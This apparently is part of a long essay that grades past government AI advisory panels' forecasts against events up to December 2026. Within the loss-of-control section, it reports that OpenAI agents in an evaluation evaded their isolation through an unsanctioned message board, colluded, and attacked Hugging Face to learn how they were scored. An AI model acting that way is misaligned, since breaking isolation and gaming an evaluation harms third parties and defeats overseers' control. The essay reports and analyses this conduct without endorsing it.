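Advanced AI is clearly a problem of the second kind, so on Pielke's account, panels that try to be arbiters should run into trouble. JASON answered its four technical questions as an arbiter, and got into trouble when it went on to dismiss the existential threat. The defence board, PCAST and the UN body openly advocated particular measures. The British scenarios of 2023 came closest to honest brokerage, since officials could test different policies against them, though they did not set out a full range of policies. But the advisers did not choose their roles freely, because their remits did much to determine them. The international panel gave no recommendations because governments had asked for none, and Kendall practically asked the defence board, in his memo, to be an advocate.

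### How much each factor mattered

An advisory group's remit strongly affected which subjects it covered but had little effect on the views it expressed. A short time limit or a narrow subject usually kept AGI out of a report. Advisers still had some freedom, since JASON commented on existential threats without being asked and the defence board neglected disasters. Groups with quite different remits held similar views on when AGI might arrive.

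Sponsors had a moderate, mostly indirect effect on the conclusions. They had the most influence before the work began, when they chose the body and the question, as the letters show directly in Lighthill's case. Their purposes also affected whether advisers counted something as a harm or a benefit. There is little evidence that sponsors dictated conclusions, and JASON's advice on AGI is evidence against it.

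**Membership probably has a modest effect on a panel's conclusions, but this is unproven for AI.** The early groups had very different members but agreed about the timing of AGI. In the larger drug study, financial ties made a clear difference only when they were to a single company. Neither finding rules out a large effect when nearly all the members have a stake in the same industry, as they do on the 2026 PCAST. No one has tested what happens when a panel has no members who take the danger seriously.

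**Secrecy had no visible effect on the published views, but its overall effect is unknown.** Open and closed groups reached similar conclusions about AGI in 2016 and 2017. Secrecy has mainly hidden evidence about the effects of membership, sponsors and remit, because outsiders can't compare drafts, dissents or whole reports they haven't seen. The 2025 generative AI briefing would be especially useful to see because it would show what the Defense Science Board wrote after its sponsor asked about harm.

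## How the advisers' predictions compare with what happened

Advisers with a narrow remit or a sponsor with a stake in their conclusions can still be right. By December 2026, enough time had passed to check many of the advisers' claims. They were mostly right about the weaknesses of the AI of their time, but much worse at predicting which methods would overcome those weaknesses and how soon.

### A scoring rule

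To score a prediction fairly, a reader has to interpret it in its authors' own terms, including their definitions, and find its time limit. If they wrote something like "immediate" instead of a date, ten years is a reasonable limit. The prediction must also be checkable, meaning that two people who disagree about AI could agree on whether it had come true. The reader can then compare a checkable prediction with the state of the world on 5 December 2026. A prediction whose time limit has not passed stays open, even if it looks wrong so far.

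This rule does not cover advice. The NSCAI set a target when it wrote that the armed forces must be ready for AI by 2025, and the commission would not be wrong if the Pentagon missed it. Scenarios are not forecasts either, and some claims are too vague to score.

| Claim | Time limit | Kind | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALPAC, 1966: no immediate prospect of useful, fully automatic translation of general scientific text | Ten years | Forecast | Right |
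| Lighthill, 1972: general systems that learn from a large store of knowledge are unrealistic before 2000 | 2000 | Forecast | Right |
| Lighthill, 1972: AI will split up and robot-building will lose its funding | About 1997 | Forecast | Mostly wrong |
| Defense Science Board, 2016: autonomy has reached a tipping point in value | None | Too vague | Not scored |
| White House officials, 2016: general AI is at least decades away | Late 2036 | Forecast | Open, but looks overconfident |
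| JASON, 2017: deep learning may affect AGI only modestly | None | Forecast | Wrong |
| JASON, 2017: neural networks may be intrinsically hard to make reliable | None | Forecast | Right so far |
| NSCAI, 2021: China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends do not change | 2031 | Conditional forecast | Open |
| NSCAI, 2021: the armed forces must be AI-ready by 2025 | 2025 | Advice | Not scored; target probably missed |
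| Government Office for Science, 2023: five futures for AI | 2030 | Scenarios | Not scored |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026: existing systems are too weak for a loss of control | Date of publication | Finding | Right on its own definition |

Six of these claims can be checked against what happened, and four were right or have been right so far. That tally means little by itself, because someone who picked other claims from the same reports would get a different tally.

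### Translation and general AI before 2000

Ten years after the ALPAC report, nobody had a system that could translate general scientific text well without human help. The US Air Force had started using a program called Systran in 1970, and the European Commission bought a version in 1976, but people usually had to correct the output when quality mattered. In 1977 a Canadian program called Météo began translating weather forecasts from English into French, mostly without correction, but it could not translate anything else.

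American funding for machine translation largely ended after the ALPAC report, which may have helped make its prediction come true. But the prediction would probably have been right even if the US government had ignored the report, because researchers in Europe and Japan kept working on the problem and did not solve it in that time either.

Lighthill was also right that general-purpose AI would not arrive before 2000. He was less accurate in predicting that AI would break up into neighbouring fields. By 1997 some of the work on automation and the brain had moved into those fields, but AI survived as a subject. Companies were also funding the kind of project he had put in category B, such as IBM's chess computer, which beat the world champion that year, and the two-legged walking robot that Honda had just shown.

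He doubted general programs because he thought people would have to supply the rules of thumb that keep a search manageable. That reasoning turned out to be incomplete. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and, by practising against itself, learned to play better than the best conventional program. This took 45 years, so he was still right about the timing.

### Drones and the tipping point

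The Defense Science Board did not say how to measure its tipping point, so its supporters could treat almost any later growth in military drones as confirmation. The Board was right about the direction of change. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, though the panel did not establish that such a drone had killed anyone.

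Russia and Ukraine have since used drones in enormous numbers. A pilot steers most of them by video, and jamming often breaks the link just before the drone reaches its target. Engineers added software that locks onto a target the pilot has chosen and flies the drone the last stretch without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that such software raised the success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

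That is a large gain from a little autonomy. Under the board's strict definition, however, a drone that follows a locked target may be only automated, not autonomous, because it does not choose among courses of action. The war is better evidence for cheap drones than for the more independent machines the board had in mind.

The Pentagon was slow to take the board's advice. In August 2023 it promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but missed that target.

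### Deep learning and its faults

JASON's prediction that deep learning might affect AGI "only modestly" has failed badly. The models behind ChatGPT and its successors are deep neural networks, and the main dispute about AGI is now whether larger or better-trained versions of them will be enough. The prediction had no date, but a claim that something will not matter is wrong once it does. The panel can defend itself technically by pointing to the word "may", but its sponsors needed advice that ruled some outcomes out.

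The panel did much better on reliability. One way to see this is through METR's *time horizon*, the measure that the British office cited in 2026. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, researchers first time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve for its chance of success on a task that takes people *t* hours:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log₂ *t*))

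The numbers *a* and *b* describe the model. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half, which happens when log₂ *t* = *a*/*b*. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, the horizon is 2³, or 8 hours. For the same model to succeed 80% of the time, tasks can be at most about 3 hours long, and for 99%, about 20 minutes. A model can therefore have a long 50% time horizon and still be unreliable in the way that worried JASON.

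Actual models show a similar gap. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The best 80% horizon did not reach 3 hours until April.

JASON predicted the consequences less accurately. It thought unreliability could be an obstacle to military use, but armies and companies adopted neural networks despite their errors. Its summary was also too optimistic about self-driving cars. Waymo did not open a driverless taxi service to the general public until October 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. Expanding the service took several more years of engineering.

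### China and the Pentagon's deadline

The NSCAI's warning about China covers the period to 2031, and it was conditional on trends that have since changed. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, a step toward the export controls that the commission had recommended. If measures like these keep China behind, the warning may have been useful in helping to prevent the outcome it described.

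China was well behind in computing power in late 2026. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres had a capacity equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. This was about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) found that Huawei's chips would provide roughly one twenty-fifth of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

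Other measures make the gap look smaller. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counted more than 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, and placed Chinese models at the frontier. Electrical capacity includes ordinary data centres and does not measure chip quality, so the computing figures are probably the better guide to who can train the largest models. The commission did not specify whether a "leader" in AI was the country with the most computing power, the best models or the most users, so people could disagree about the result even in 2031.

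The 2025 deadline was easier to check. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the Pentagon had not defined its AI workforce. Two years later the department gave its roughly three million staff access to commercial AI models through a single website. Some of the software arrived by the deadline, but there is little sign that the basic skills and shared data the commission wanted had reached the whole force.

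### Scenarios and loss of control

The British scenarios of 2023 were not presented as forecasts, so they cannot have failed as forecasts. Still, the world of 2026 looks much more like the scenarios with capable systems than like "AI Disappoints". The office that published them replaced them in June 2026, less than halfway to 2030, though scenarios that become outdated quickly can still be useful for testing policy.

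In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a hard test of the international panel's finding from that February. Researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had used an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

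By the panel's definition, this was not a loss of control, because people regained control without extreme cost, so the finding still holds. But the panel had described the early signs as coming from laboratories, which was out of date by the summer. The panel never claimed that real incidents were far away, but a reader who inferred this from "too weak" would have been badly misled.

### Is general AI still decades away?

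The White House officials wrote in October 2016 that general AI was at least decades away and very unlikely within 20 years. "Decades" means at least 20 years, so both predictions cover the period to late 2036. Whether they are already wrong depends on the definition of general AI.

The evidence against it comes mainly from tasks with checkable answers. In September 2026 OpenAI published AI agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reported in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models could complete some checkable tasks that take skilled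 people up to 27 hours. This time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

The same METR update included tasks that required judgement, and the models did worse on these. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

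| What counts as general AI | Reached by December 2026? | Verdict on the 2016 claim |
|---|---|---|
| One system that does advanced work in many subjects when someone can check the answers | Largely | Wrong |
| The officials' definition: at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks | No, because of weak spots such as judgement | Open |
| JASON's stricter version, with long-term goals and intent | Doubtful, since agents can pursue a goal for days but people usually set it | Open |
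| Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | No | Open |

The claim should be judged by the officials' own definition, which leaves it open because they did not specify which person AI systems must match. An ordinary person could not design a useful test for METR either, or prove a new theorem about fluids. Today's systems fall short of an average adult at a desk in only a few areas, but they are much further from matching the best human expert in every subject.

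Two of the three milestones that the officials collected as warning signs appeared within ten years of a report that put the event itself at least 20 years away. For the second milestone, a single kind of model now translates, writes programs and proves theorems, which once required separate methods. For the third, chatbots can use what they learned in one language to write poems in another. The housecleaning robot, the example for the first, has not arrived.

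Extrapolating the growth in the time horizon gives a rough idea of how likely the claim is to turn out wrong. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times the current horizon of 27 hours. Reaching it would take a little over six doublings. At the recent rate, that would take about 22 months, until late 2028. At the older rate of seven months per doubling, it would happen in 2030. Both dates are well before 2036.

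Naam (2026) gives good reasons to distrust this calculation. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared such extrapolations with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the real-work horizon grew as fast as the extrapolated one, a 33-fold error would delay the result by only five doublings, or about a year and a half. But Naam found that OpenAI's real-work horizon was growing much more slowly.

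Statisticians have other doubts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that getting from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so each doubling may not be equally difficult. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Neither analysis addresses whether a machine that can do a year of checkable programming could also run a hospital.

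It is also uncertain how far AI will speed up its own development, a possibility I. J. Good suggested in 1965. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR study that found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders cannot properly check these findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the investigators found most informative.

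The officials may still be right about 2036. Their confidence is harder to defend, because they had little basis for ruling out an earlier date and events in the first ten years have mostly contradicted their reasoning.

### What other people expected

Advisers deserve less blame for an error that nearly everyone made. In a 2016 review of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, though later writers often exaggerated how much there was. Some famous predictions from the period were wrong. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within 20 years, and Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before 2000.

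Lighthill did better than either of them, but he judged timing no better than ordinary AI researchers did. In 1972 Donald Michie, his fiercest critic, polled British and American computer scientists on when AI would reach the level of an adult human. Almost all expected it to take at least 20 years, and they split fairly evenly between 20, 50 and more than 50. Lighthill accused the field of exaggeration, but most of the researchers polled gave fairly cautious estimates.

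The best comparison for 2016 is *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. They asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 352 replied. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. A straight line between those points gives about 22% by 2036. The survey's standard was stricter than the White House's, so the chance of general AI as the officials defined it should have been at least as high. The officials, who called it "very unlikely", were therefore more confident than the researchers that it would not arrive by then.

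The survey also shows how much such numbers depend on how the question is worded. When Grace's team asked some of the researchers about the automation of every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, the date for a 50% chance moved to about 2138. An adviser could have used the same survey to justify either some urgency or none.

The researchers' views on danger fit poorly with JASON's remark that most computer scientists found existential fears uninformed. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Many more respondents wanted society to raise the priority of AI safety research than to lower it. This is evidence that JASON misjudged opinion, although the survey covered only machine learning researchers, not all computer scientists, and JASON could not have used the results because it finished its report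 before they came out.

The prediction that advanced AI was far off was conventional. Sven Koenig, writing to the White House for a computing society's AI group, said superintelligence was decades away and might never come, according to the submissions MIRI collected. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) still reported that experts generally expected general AI to take many decades. The dispute over superintelligence was only partly about timing. Baum (2016) wrote that one camp wanted to act on the danger even if it was centuries away, while the other preferred to work on existing AI. Opinion on timing visibly shifted only later. The Foresight Institute (2022) reported on a meeting called because some researchers now expected AGI sooner.

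A few people had long expected human-level AI to come sooner. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave it a 50% chance by 2028, a forecast that looks far more plausible now than it did then. But optimistic forecasts were not reliable either. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better, but hospitals still need them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted this as one of four misses among five settled predictions. It selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so it probably makes forecasters look worse than they are.

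Some of the warnings sent to the White House in 2016 have proved more accurate than the predicted dates. Nick Bostrom's institute asked for research on "reward hacking", in which a system finds an unintended shortcut to a high score, and on how to supervise systems that act more independently. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, apparently to learn how a test was scored. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce told the same officials that AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit", but the agents' message board is a clear counterexample.

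More recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's progress too. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of a Millennium problem in about 2054. OpenAI published its agents' computer-checked solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He found that superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

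One reason is that progress sped up. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, though it may have been limited to mathematics and programming. Advisers writing in 2016 could not have known about it.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. Cotra guessed in January 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, and by March she thought this was much too low. METR's November figure was 27 hours. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the numbers are not quite comparable, but her first guess now looks good. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%.

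### What hindsight can show about advice

A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose that in 2016 one adviser gave general AI a 5% chance of arriving within ten years, and another gave it 25%. By the officials' definition, it did not arrive. The first adviser had put 95% on that result and the second 75%, so the outcome favours the first by a ratio of only about 1.3 to 1. If general AI had arrived, the outcome would have favoured the second by 5 to 1. Forecasters who think dramatic change is unlikely will therefore usually look slightly better than those who give it higher odds, but they will look much worse when it happens.

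The early claims about AGI also all depend on when it arrives. If it arrives in 2030, the White House officials, the French politicians and many of the experts they consulted will all have misjudged it. That should count as roughly one shared mistake rather than several separate ones.

An adviser can make a correct forecast and still give bad advice. Lighthill was right that general AI was far away, but he wanted to stop funding the kind of basic research that eventually produced it. Advice to prepare for a danger can also be sensible even if the danger never appears. Suppose that preparing for a loss of control costs $1 billion, that it would prevent $100 billion of harm if needed, and that the chance of needing it is 10%. The preparation would prevent $10 billion of harm on average, ten times its cost, but there is a 90% chance that it will look like a waste.

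Hindsight is more useful for finding errors that advisers could have avoided using what they knew at the time. The White House officials called general AI very unlikely by 2036, although the survey they cited pointed to a much higher chance. JASON knew that larger networks and more data kept improving results, but did not consider how far the improvement might go. Both criticisms are fair whatever happens by 2036. ALPAC, however, could not reasonably have foreseen the neural networks that made translation cheap half a century later.

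None of the claims in the scorecard included a numerical probability, and most had no precise date. The officials of 2016 came closest when they called an outcome "very unlikely" within 20 years. If they had written 10% by 2036 and added a figure for 2026, readers could have compared those numbers with the surveys immediately, and later governments could have checked whether events the officials called 10% likely happened about one time in ten.
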